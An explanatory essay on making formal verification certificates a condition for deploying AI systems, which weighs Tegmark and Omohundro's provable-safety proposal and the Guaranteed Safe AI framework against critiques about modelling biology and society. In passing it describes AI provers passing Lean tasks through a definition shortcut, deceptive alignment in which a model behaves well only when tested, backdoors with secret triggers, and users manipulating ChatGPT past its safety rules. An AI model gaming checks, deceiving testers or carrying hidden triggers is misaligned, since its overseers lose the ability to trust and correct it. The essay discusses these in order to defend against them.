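# Formal verification certificates as a condition for deploying AI systems, and whether safety can be guaranteed independently of the model

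## Proofs, specifications and certificates

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system meets a precisely stated requirement. The field took shape in the 1980s, and by 2000 engineers routinely used automated provers to check chip designs and critical software. Some researchers now want to make formal verification a condition of deploying AI systems. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that powerful hardware should run only software that comes with a proof that it meets agreed safety standards.

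A *specification* is the property to prove, written in a formal language. A *verifier* is a program or procedure that searches for a proof that a system meets its specification. A *checker* is a much smaller program that confirms a finished proof. The *certificate* is the proof, or similar mathematical evidence, in a form that a third party can check.

### What a test covers and what a proof covers

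Consider a dose limiter, a few lines of software inside an infusion pump. Some other program requests a dose of $x$ milligrams, and $x$ may be any number at all, including an absurd one. The limiter outputs

$$u = \min(\max(x, 0), 10).$$

The specification is that $0 \le u \le 10$ for every real number $x$. The proof goes by cases:

- If $x < 0$, then $\max(x, 0) = 0$, so $u = \min(0, 10) = 0$.
- If $0 \le x \le 10$, then $\max(x, 0) = x$ and $u = x$, which lies in the range by assumption.
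- If $x > 10$, then $\max(x, 0) = x$, so $u = \min(x, 10) = 10$.

These cases cover every real number, so the specification holds for any real $x$, regardless of where $x$ came from.

If a tester feeds the limiter a thousand values and every output is in range, the tester knows only that it works on those values, and a 64-bit number has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible bit patterns. If the tester drew the values at random from the requests the pump will meet in use, a thousand passes justify about 95 per cent confidence that the limiter fails on fewer than 3 requests in 1,000. That still allows some failures, and it no longer applies if the requests come from a different distribution, for instance because someone is searching for an input that makes the limiter fail. Suppose a programmer left in a debugging line that outputs 500 when $x$ is exactly 7.3125. A thousand random tests would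 almost certainly miss it, but the proof would fail at the middle case, because $u = x$ would no longer be true for every $x$ in that case.

Tests have one advantage over proofs, which is that they run the real machine, including the parts nobody thought to write a theorem about. For example, ten AI agents wrote a data-compression program called lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. One of the theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any input smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post of April 2026, describes how a programmer set a Claude agent to attack the program with random and malformed files. In 105,823,818 runs, the agent found no memory faults in the verified code. It did find a crash in the part that reads archive headers, which had no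 theorem, and a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. The runs added little to the theorem, since they covered only a tiny fraction of the inputs below a gigabyte, but they were useful for testing the code around it.

### Hard to find, cheap to check

A formal proof is a string of symbols, and as Tegmark and Omohundro point out, the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with the length allowed. Finding a proof means searching through these candidates, while checking one only requires confirming that each line follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. Verifiers for Metamath, a minimal proof language, do only this checking and make no logical inferences of their own. Tegmark and Omohundro cite one that is 300 lines of Python and runs in linear time.

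In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee used this asymmetry to develop proof-carrying code, which lets an operating system safely run an untrusted program in its kernel, where a fault could crash the whole machine. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996), the recipient publishes a safety policy. The producer derives from the program a logical statement that implies the program obeys the policy, proves that statement, and ships the proof with the code. The recipient derives the statement again from the code it received, checks the proof against it, and, if the proof is valid, runs the program with no further safety checks.

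For the dose limiter, the pump would use the delivered machine code to compute a statement that the output lies between 0 and 10 for every $x$, then check whether the vendor's proof proves that statement. If somebody swaps the code during delivery, the statement will normally change and the old proof will no longer prove it. Altered code gets through only if it still obeys the policy, which makes it harmless as the policy defines harm.

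Necula and Lee tried this on four packet filters, programs of 8 to 47 instructions that select the network traffic an application receives. Their prover, which they called a toy, needed about 5 to 10 seconds per proof when it ran unaided. Checking a proof took between 0.78 and 2.35 milliseconds, thousands of times less, and the checker was about five pages of C.

The filters were easy cases because they contained no loops. For a 39-instruction checksum routine with a loop, the researchers had to write a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass, by hand. Proving such statements is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm settles every case, and the proofs can in principle grow exponentially with the size of the program. Fast checking therefore helps only once somebody has a proof of manageable size.

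The asymmetry is attractive for AI because the prover can be anyone or anything. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that when language models write proofs in unsupervised runs, a reader has to trust the checker but can ignore the models' reasoning.

### Soundness, completeness and the trusted base

A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it accepts every true property in its class. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

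Builders of verifiers for safety work generally preserve soundness and give up some completeness to gain speed. Suppose a verifier tracks only the range of each quantity. If $x$ lies between 0 and 10, it computes that $x - x + 5$ lies between $-5$ and $15$, because it doesn't track that both occurrences of $x$ are the same number. The true value is always 5, so the computed range is correct but too wide to prove that the expression stays between 0 and 10. A failure to prove safety is therefore no evidence of danger unless the verifier also produces a counterexample.

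The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a certificate to guarantee what it appears to guarantee. Under proof-carrying code, according to Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the recipient needs to trust only the implementation of a simple checking algorithm and the soundness of the safety policy. The recipient does not need to trust the producer, the compiler or the prover. A certificate about an AI system acting in the world has a larger trusted base, because the policy has to describe the world as well as the program.

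### Four links

A certificate for the dose limiter protects a patient only if the specification matches what people want, the world model is accurate, the verified system is the one deployed, and the checker is correct.

Even short specifications are easy to get wrong. A limiter satisfies $0 \le u \le 10$ if it always outputs 0 and delivers no medicine, or if it delivers 10 milligrams every minute until the bag is empty. Formal languages also have conventions that an engineer may not expect. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) lists several from Lean's arithmetic, including that $2/0 = 0$ and that $2 - 3 = 0$ for natural numbers. An engineer who specified "prescribed dose minus delivered dose equals zero" over natural numbers would therefore certify a pump that delivers 12 milligrams when the prescription is 10.

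AI provers make this worse because they are good at satisfying whatever somebody wrote down. In a 2026 research swarm that the survey describes, Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks through a shortcut in a definition rather than a real proof. *AI4SLT* (2026), a library of formal statistics, reports three wrong statements that survived several rounds of an AI reviewing its own work and were exposed only when a person constructed counterexamples. However, a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so it is practical for people to read it closely.

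The *world model* is the mathematical description of the system's surroundings on which a proof relies. The bare limiter hardly needs one. A claim about the patient does. Let $c_t$ be the concentration of the drug in the blood after $t$ hours, in milligrams per litre, and suppose the body retains 80 per cent of it each hour while each milligram delivered adds 0.1:

$$c_{t+1} = 0.8\,c_t + 0.1\,u_t.$$

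If the concentration starts at zero, it never exceeds 5. This follows by induction, because if $c_t \le 5$ and $u_t \le 10$, then $c_{t+1} \le 0.8 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 10 = 5$. But if the pump is connected to a patient with failing kidneys who retains 95 per cent each hour, the concentration climbs towards 20 under steady maximum dosing, four times the certified bound. A checker would find no mistake in the proof, because the proof is valid but its premise of 80 per cent retention is false for this patient.

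The deployed system can differ from the verified one after a software update, or if a second route to the pump motor bypasses the limiter. Its arithmetic can also differ. The proof by cases assumed that $x$ is a real number, but floating-point hardware also has the value NaN ("not a number"), for which every ordering comparison is false. If the programmer wrote the limiter as "if $x < 0$ output 0, if $x > 10$ output 10, otherwise output $x$", NaN passes through to the motor. Necula and Lee's proof rules account for a related discrepancy. On their processor, adding a number and then subtracting it restores the original value only if that value was valid for a register. Proof-carrying code prevents much of the mismatch between verified and deployed systems because the recipient analyses the delivered machine code itself, but Necula and Lee's model of the processor left out the cache, timing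 and interrupts.

The checker itself can also be faulty. In Lean, the core checking program is the kernel, and *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) defines a soundness bug as a fault that lets someone obtain a kernel-certified proof of the proposition False. Anything follows from False, so a vendor who knew of such a bug could certify a limiter that caps doses at 1,000. Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026 describe a fix for a bug of this kind. The independent checker nanoda did not share the bug but had an unrelated one, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the Lean bug, showed that one malicious proof could exploit both. Lean's release notes of 14 September 2026 reported three more ways to prove False, which a researcher at OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. One of them was in the runtime, outside the kernel proper. The same month, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that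 fits the margin* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, showed Lean displaying a nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct because of a fault in a string-handling function.

The September notes add that those three faults need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly for proofs from an untrusted source. A certificate regime would normally receive proofs from such sources. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proving, argues that the regress of who checks the checker never ends, since the kernel depends on a compiler and an operating system. Strictly speaking this is right, and *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) concedes that no certificate exists for the claim that Lean's present kernel accepts only valid derivations. But it is better to rely on a small program that many hostile parties attack and repair than on a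 large one. Metamath has more than a dozen verifiers, and the notes to Levien's *mmverify.py* explain that having different people write them in different languages lowers the risk that one defect lets a bad proof through.

Proof checking is also the step where machines are best at catching errors. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) planted errors in proofs about games and in the models behind those proofs. A Python checker and a Lean-based procedure each rejected all 12 invalid certificates. The Lean procedure also flagged all six theorems that held only vacuously, because their premises could never be true or their set of starting states was empty. Neither method detected the errors planted in the models' rules, or the theorems about the wrong goal or the wrong version of a model.

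### Certificates and approvals

In everyday English, a certificate is often a document that an authority issues. Such a certificate is an *approval*, a regulator's or auditor's decision that a system may be deployed, which in practice differs from a proof. Necula objected to schemes that rely on a trusted person's signature because trusted people make errors and sometimes act maliciously. He and Lee noted that someone can attach a digital signature to an unsafe program as easily as to a safe one. Anyone with a checker can confirm a proof without relying on such an authority.

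Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposal to drug regulation, in which a company must satisfy experts at the US Food and Drug Administration before it sells a product. The comparison is loose, because drug approval rests on trials, which test a sample, and on a judgement that the benefits outweigh the risks. A certificate can prove that the limiter never outputs more than 10 milligrams, but someone still has to decide whether that amount is tolerable, for which drug, and for patients with what kidney function. The stated conditions of use, such as the drug and the patients' kidney function, make up the certificate's *operating domain*. A regulator might demand a certificate and still refuse approval, or approve a pump that has none.

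For AI systems, the dispute is largely over how well the four links can hold. Advocates of mandatory proof would bar sufficiently powerful systems from deployment without a certificate, arguing that testing cannot rule out the failure an adversary will look for. Sceptics reply that the most important harms depend on people and the physical world, and that nobody can specify or model these well enough for a proof to cover such harms. Others would leave the AI model unproved and verify the conventional software around it. Many would have regulators or auditors approve systems based on tests, audits and *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence of any kind, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

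## The case for requiring a proof before deployment

Tegmark and Omohundro plan for an adversary that looks for flaws and exploits them, whereas much of safety engineering deals with accidents. The adversary could be an AI system more capable than its designers or a person using one. They doubt that training a model to behave well can withstand either. AI companies adjust their models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a network to produce what people rate highly. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a theoretical result that any training which makes bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it leaves a model vulnerable to adversarial prompts. Care at the leading laboratories would not be enough either. When Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, somebody leaked its weights within a week.

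### A falsehood has no proof

A more intelligent system may be better at deceiving inspectors, but it cannot construct a valid proof of a false statement. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on this limit in their proposal. People would control the specification and the checker, and an untrusted AI could write the program and the proof. This is proof-carrying code with a producer that may be dishonest and much more intelligent than the recipient.

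The limit applies to proofs but not to the checker, which is a program and can have faults like those in Lean. An adversary would look for such faults first, which is a reason to want, as Tegmark and Omohundro do, a checker short enough for people to read and understand.

They also argue that only a proof is sufficient. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since a computer has finitely many states, they reason that if a safety property of the computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful adversary may well find it.

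Every finite machine either has a proof of safety or can be attacked. To find out which, one could list every state the machine can reach from its initial state under any input. If the list contains no dangerous state, it is a proof of safety. If it contains one, the path to that state is an attack. But a machine with $n$ bits of memory can have $2^n$ states, and 300 bits already give about $2 \times 10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a proof can exist that is too long for anyone to write down.

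Tegmark and Omohundro's second reason for requiring a proof does not depend on the theorem. They accept that a system could be safe even if no one has proved it, but people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, both of which a capable adversary can manipulate.

### Hardware that runs only proved code

A proof protects nobody if an attacker can run a different program. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want *provably compliant hardware*, meaning devices that act only under a *provable contract*. A provable contract is a rule that secure hardware enforces by checking a proof or a cryptographic signature before it allows an action. The idea extends blockchain smart contracts, which execute payments automatically when coded conditions hold, to physical machines.

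A DNA synthesiser might require each customer to send a genetic sequence together with a proof that the sequence meets the published specification. A tamper-resistant chip inside the machine would check the proof and, if it was valid, sign the command that starts the synthesis. If somebody opened the case, sensors would trigger the chip to erase its cryptographic keys, and the machine would stop working. A further contract, which Tegmark and Omohundro call a provable meta-contract, would govern changes to the specification, for example by setting a voting procedure.

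They would put such checks at many points. In one scenario, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it, spread it with drones and publicise the attack with bots. The proposal would require a proof at each stage: from the design software, the computers running it, the factory selling the chips, the synthesiser and the drones. It gives first priority to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, and the factories that make them. Controlled GPUs could also have simpler restrictions, such as an expiry date, a geographic limit, or a need for a steady supply of digital tokens from a regulator, who could stop the AI by withholding them.

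The hardware is the least developed part of the plan. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack in which someone hides a capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it opens a backdoor. They list proofs of tamper detection among the unsolved problems.

Their comparison with drug approval mainly concerns the developer's burden of proof. Any potentially harmful AI, like a new drug, would stay out of use until its developer had shown that it meets safety standards that society agrees on. Tegmark and Omohundro expect this to make developers invest in proving safety, just as drug companies pay for clinical trials when the law makes sales depend on them. Every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to ensure that its machines cannot run code without a valid proof, whereas drug law relies on officials and courts for enforcement.

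### Replacing the network with code

The rule would keep most of today's AI models out of deployment, and Tegmark and Omohundro accept this. They expect that powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for easy verification. They think networks are useful for discovering algorithms but aren't needed to run them. Training works because a network's output varies smoothly with its parameters, so a computer can improve them in small steps, which it can't do when searching through all possible Python programs. This advantage ends with training, and conventional code could then do the same job about as fast.

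The proposal describes two ways to get from a network to code. A language model can write the program directly, or a second AI can examine the trained network, work out the algorithm it has learned and rewrite it as conventional code. The second route is an ambitious use of *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how networks compute their outputs. Tegmark described a small success with it in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk about the proposal. He and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, and an automated tool turned what the network had learned into Python. They then proved in Dafny, a language for verified programs, that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training set.

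Tegmark called this a toy example. It is also a favourable one, because people already knew a short algorithm for addition, whereas nobody knows whether a short program exists for giving legal advice or holding a conversation. Tegmark suggests that most of a language model's parameters store facts, which developers could move into a database, leaving a much smaller algorithm to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro also acknowledge that a system able to express all its own knowledge as code may have to be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and that it may be too late by the time such a system exists.

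Tegmark and Omohundro's optimism about automated proof has held up better. In 2023 they cited a system that proved 82.6 per cent of Metamath theorems, up from 56.5 per cent for a system two years older, but people had still needed "gargantuan effort" to verify an operating system such as seL4. By April 2026, AI agents had written and verified the compression program lean-zip. Its main specification fits in one sentence, though, which makes it much easier to verify than most of what they want to verify.

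### Guaranteed safe AI

At the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, several researchers discovered how similar their plans were. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, combined these plans into one framework. The 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They define a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a verifier derives from a world model and a safety specification, under three conditions:

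- The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.
- The world model covers every potential future effect of the system that matters to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of including too much.

Without a world model, a verifier can establish facts only about outputs, such as the size of a dose, but people usually care about outcomes, such as what happens to the patient. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three components by how much safety it would provide if it worked. They use "verifier" broadly, so a verifier at the lower levels is only a set of tests.

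| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges follow their intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, which developers test against models that people wrote | Natural language, which a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
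| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts audit in full | Hand-written, for limited properties that are easy to formalise | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Formal logic, with neural networks linking some human concepts to physical states | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the property must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
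| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what a finite run has missed |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

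The dose limiter's proof by cases would rank at level 5 for its world model, level 3 for its specification and level 10 for its verifier. Its world model would rank at level 5 because the proof holds in any surroundings. A modest property can therefore earn high marks today. A sound abstraction, which ranks at level 4 for world models, is a simplified model that allows for everything the underlying physics allows. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics would leave gaps, because a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply.

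"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because a short program can check a proof that no person could read. The paper colour-codes approaches to world models and specifications as qualifying, possibly qualifying or failing, but its text states no minimum level for either. Its definition of guaranteed safe AI rules out level 0 for both, and the machine-learned world models it recommends for research start at level 2.

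#### Guarantees weaker than a proof of safety

For a system to count as guaranteed safe, the verifier may prove an upper bound on the probability of harm rather than prove that harm is impossible. For example, it may prove that the chance of violating the specification is at most one in a million under the world model. Where nobody can find a proof or define the harm formally, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of such a bound that converges as the verifier does more computation.

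The estimate is much weaker than the proved bound. Let $\hat{p}_k$ be the estimate after $k$ hours of computation, and suppose that it converges to a valid upper bound $p$. It could still be far from $p$ after a thousand hours, or after a million. If the verifier also supplies a known error bound $e_k$, with $|\hat{p}_k - p| \le e_k$, the developer can stop after a finite time and rely on $\hat{p}_k + e_k$. Level 8 requires a finite-time bound of this general kind, unlike levels 6 and 7. Yet the definition also allows "asymptotic" guarantees, which have no such bound. A law that copied the definition word for word could therefore let a company deploy a system before it had any usable number.

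Each of these guarantees also depends on the world model, which may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues account for this with a simple bound. If a proof covers $n$ time steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the system meets its specification in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For an infusion pump that acts once an hour for a year, $n = 8{,}760$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the guaranteed probability is about 99.1 per cent. To bring the year's risk below one in a million, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about one in nine billion, and someone would have to justify that figure with evidence about patients.

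For people and other parts of the world that are hard to predict, the proposal is to leave their behaviour open. The world model specifies a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must establish safety for all of them. The pump's world model could, for instance, allow patients to retain any share of the drug up to 95 per cent each hour, instead of assuming 80 per cent. The certified ceiling on the blood concentration then rises from 5 to 20 milligrams per litre. Bringing it back to 5 would require capping the hourly dose at 2.5 milligrams rather than 10, because $0.95 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 2.5 = 5$. The certificate would then cover patients with failing kidneys, but the lower cap would also limit patients with healthy kidneys to a quarter of the former maximum dose.

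Critics doubt that anyone could build an adequate model of society. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI powerful enough to endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. They add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

#### Agnosticism about the core AI

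Dalrymple and colleagues take no position on how developers build the AI at the centre of the system. If the verifier can show that the AI, or just its output, satisfies the specification, the guarantee holds even if nobody understands the AI's internals. A developer could use an opaque network to propose plans and carry out only those that come with a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would allow this too, although they expect verified code to replace networks in most powerful deployed systems.

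Verification may also be easier if it doesn't have to analyze the network itself. The rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, and a model of a system's surroundings may likewise be simpler than the policy that acts in them. Dalrymple and colleagues call this an empirical question whose answer may vary by domain.

To write all the proofs, proponents propose an AI that trains only on mathematics and computer science and interacts only with a theorem prover. It would know little about the outside world, which limits what it could do there. Once good specifications and methods exist, they expect the cost of verifying each new system to fall, whereas developers have to repeat thorough testing for every model.

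### The argument that testing cannot suffice

Dalrymple and colleagues grant that tests find real faults and that better testing gives better bounds. For example, if two sensors each miss an obstacle at most once in a thousand times, and their failures are independent, both miss it at most once in a million. But they object to the assumptions behind such figures. In this example, the failures are not independent if fog blinds both sensors.

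Another of the paper's examples is an autonomous car that drives a million miles without the test driver intervening. The paper infers that the car's failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same conditions. The data support that claim with about 63 per cent confidence, and they support a rate below three per million miles with 95 per cent confidence. But other drivers may become more aggressive as they get used to autonomous cars, and these estimates would then no longer apply. A powerful AI in wide use would change its surroundings much more than a car does, so the paper argues that developers should assume conditions will shift.

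Tests can also miss failures that are deliberately hidden. An AI might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then, which researchers call deceptive alignment. An attacker might plant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger, and cryptographic methods can make the trigger extremely hard to find. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite ChatGPT, which users manipulated into breaking its safety rules within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

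Proponents cite bridges to show what engineers can achieve with better theory. About 25 per cent of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the rate later fell below 0.4 per cent per decade. Co-authors Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber drew the same comparison in *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Goldhaber said that developers should make an affirmative case for safety in a specific area, for example by showing that an AI managing power infrastructure has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving its permitted range. The history of bridges is good evidence for quantitative engineering but weaker evidence for formal proof, since engineers reached those failure rates without machine-checked theorems.

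Dalrymple and colleagues therefore conclude that once an AI system passes some threshold of risk or capability, its developers should have to show that it is safe, with evidence that justifies high confidence. They do not set the threshold, but they refer to the AI Safety Levels that Anthropic introduced in 2023. They expect stronger guarantees to become increasingly critical from level 3, at which a system substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows low-level autonomy. Because nobody knows when AI will reach each level, they also recommend spending on cheaper methods, including tests. Partial results such as verified kill switches would be useful even if the larger programme failed.

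Proponents also see political advantages. Regulators and the public can dispute a written specification and world model, which is hard to do with an opaque training process. Rival states could check each other's certificates without trusting each other, much as nuclear treaties have depended on each side's ability to verify what the other does.

### What each advocate would require

Tegmark and Omohundro propose the most demanding rule, under which sufficiently powerful hardware would run only code that carries a proof of compliance. Because the rule applies to the hardware, it would cover every program on those machines, AI or not.

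Tegmark's narrower proposal in *Provably Safe AI* is that AGI without provable safety bounds, or "without quantitative safety bounds at least", should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs with no figures on how many people will suffer bad side effects. Side-effect rates come from clinical trials, so a literal reading of the fallback wording would permit an AGI whose developer had only statistics from tests, but the paper he co-authored with Dalrymple and colleagues treats tests alone as insufficient.

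According to The New World, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants developers to demonstrate before deployment that the risk of losing control is below a strictly defined threshold, and suggests that people might accept an extinction risk of one in 100 million. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he gives a range of one in 100 million to one in a billion. He reasons that if one nuclear meltdown in ten million years is acceptable, extinction has to be rarer still. The same article reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the probability of catastrophic harm to humanity at 25 per cent, and that Google's Sundar Pichai put it at 10 per cent.

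Russell does not always mention proof, but a threshold of one in 100 million for a system's annual risk of catastrophe practically rules out relying on trials. Showing by experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the risk is below this threshold would take about 300 million system-years without a catastrophe. Only an argument from how the system works could support a claim that the risk is so low.

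At other times Russell has asked for something looser. In September 2023, Fortune (2023) reported his call for red lines that would put a company's existence at risk if it crossed them. At an AI summit that NDTV covered, he urged governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. According to summaries in AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026) and by AInauten, his June 2026 *Guardian* column calls for licensing and minimum safety standards before companies build and release frontier systems. This scheme would involve verification certificates only if the minimum standards required them.

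The physicist Anthony Aguirre would rather nobody built AGI for now. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard caps on the computation that AI systems may use, and rules that tighten as risk increases. The most capable and dangerous systems would need "extensive safety and controllability guarantees" before both development and deployment. The book defines a guarantee as a number for the probability of something happening and a reason to believe that number. Systems that act more autonomously would need stronger guarantees than an AI that only advises people. Proof is the strictest standard in the scheme. An appendix would let an international agency raise the cap on computation if it judged this safe, "at say the level of provable safety guarantees".

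A risk-tier scheme from the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy organisation, lists safety cases and technical specifications as examples of what developers would have to provide before deployment. A safety case may contain a proof but does not have to. The UK's research agency ARIA has made "AI with quantitative safety guarantees" the goal of a research programme. The programme reflects a judgement that such systems may be feasible, but it sets no condition for deploying others.

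These rules would treat the same product differently. Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to set the doses on its infusion pumps. If the agent runs on powerful enough chips, Tegmark and Omohundro would require a proof before those chips executed its code. Aguirre would want a credible probability of failure, because the agent acts on its own. Tegmark's proposed ban would not apply, since the agent is not an AGI. Russell's licensing scheme would affect the agent only if it used a frontier model.

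## The case that proof cannot cover the harms that matter

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and Andrew Dickson, in his essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, dispute that proofs could protect people from the worst harms of AI, because those harms happen in bodies and societies, which nobody can describe as exactly as a program. Both value formal verification for software, and Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests programs against stated properties. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI framework, considered theirs the two most substantive critiques in her post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

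### From the program to the world

Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers ran a formal verification tool on its onboard software. Dickson, quoted by Ammann, points out that this guaranteed only that the software would run as designed. It did not cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about four fifths of it. Dickson expects the same with AI. He adds that a proof of safe physical behaviour would be worth a fortune to makers of cars and drones, so if such proofs were practical, some should already exist.

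Hatfield-Dodds sees a substantial difficulty in each gap between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. A world model is supposed to bridge the last gap, but he thinks it only moves the problem, because the developer must then convince everyone that the model matches the world. He would rather developers spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't.

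Ammann agrees that every guarantee is about a model and that no model is perfect, but she argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. Suppose a world model specifies only that a machine's temperature stays below 50 degrees. This is true whether the temperature is 12 degrees or 49, and it is enough to prove that a part that melts at 60 degrees will not melt. Such a model is a *sound over-approximation*, meaning that it allows everything that can happen and probably some things that can't. Modellers can build one by using probabilities for what they can estimate and sets of possibilities for what they can't.

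A model can also be sound but too broad to be useful. The claim that a part's temperature lies between absolute zero and a billion degrees is true, but it proves nothing useful about the part. One commenter on Ammann's post, who had attended the workshop that drafted the framework, called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible for the problems that matter. The dispute is therefore about whether anyone can write a model of a given domain that is broad enough to be true but still specific enough to prove something useful.

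Ammann offers a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind as an encouraging case. Its engineers trained it in simulation, where contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was hardest to model. An approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but she notes that it has no certified error bound. A model that is roughly right most of the time can win at table tennis, but it cannot support a certificate, which requires that the model never underestimate the danger.

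### What a proof that DNA is harmless would need

Both critics use DNA synthesis as an example. Suppose a synthesis machine may make a genetic sequence that a customer orders only with a proof that the sequence cannot harm people. The proof would need premises about what human cells would produce from the sequence and what those products would do over several years. It would also need premises about use, since someone could package the sequence in a virus or insert it into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

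Dickson thinks only a complete physical simulation would be enough. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of a single cell's life, choosing an unusually simple cell to make this possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a year contains 26,280 periods of 20 minutes. Simulating one body for one year would therefore take nearly $10^{18}$ such runs, even if human cells were as simple as that one and never interacted. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", given how much of the RNA in the human body biologists still can't explain.

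Advocates have answered this with several different specifications, each weaker than harmlessness.

Ammann argues that ruling out infection is much easier than predicting an illness. A modeller would simulate how each protein that the virus codes for interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, using a tiny patch of membrane. If no viral protein can help the virus enter, the virus cannot infect anyone. For a virus with 30 proteins and cells with 3,000, the modeller would have to simulate 90,000 pairs, which is a lot of work but far less than simulating a body. Ammann concedes that the rule would also block some useful gene therapies and that her wider plan is too hard for current methods. The rule would also miss toxins, which do not need a virus to carry them into a cell. And if two viral proteins open the membrane only when they act together, modelling one pair at a time won't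 reveal it.

Omohundro says in a comment on the same post that he and Tegmark meant for a biosafety board, not a machine, to decide which sequences are safe. The board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the synthesiser cannot make anything else. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the reverse, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, as one of the easier early projects.

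| What the certificate establishes | What the world model has to describe | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence cannot harm anyone | Human biology and every use people might make of the sequence | Nothing, if anyone could write such a model |
| No viral protein from the sequence can open a human cell | Contacts between viral proteins and human membrane proteins | Toxins, gene editing, proteins that act together |
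| The machine cannot make any listed pathogen | The machine | Pathogens that nobody has listed |
| The machine can make only permitted sequences | The machine | A mistake by the board, or someone joining permitted pieces into a harmful whole |

Under the last two specifications, people make the biological judgments. The board decides what to approve, and the certificate shows only that the machine obeys that decision. This is useful, but it hampers research, because scientists often want a sequence that nobody has made before, and there are $4^{100}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$, possible sequences of 100 letters. Omohundro's answer also doesn't defend everything that advocates have proposed. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Omohundro, describe an AI that could verify whether the risk of harmful applications of a given sequence stays below a conservative bound. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds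 are right that nobody knows how to do this.

Dickson also argues that a buyer can't easily tell whether a synthesiser matches the one described in the proof, because it could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. Ammann would use cryptography to tie each certificate to its device, but grants that this works only if the hardware resists tampering.

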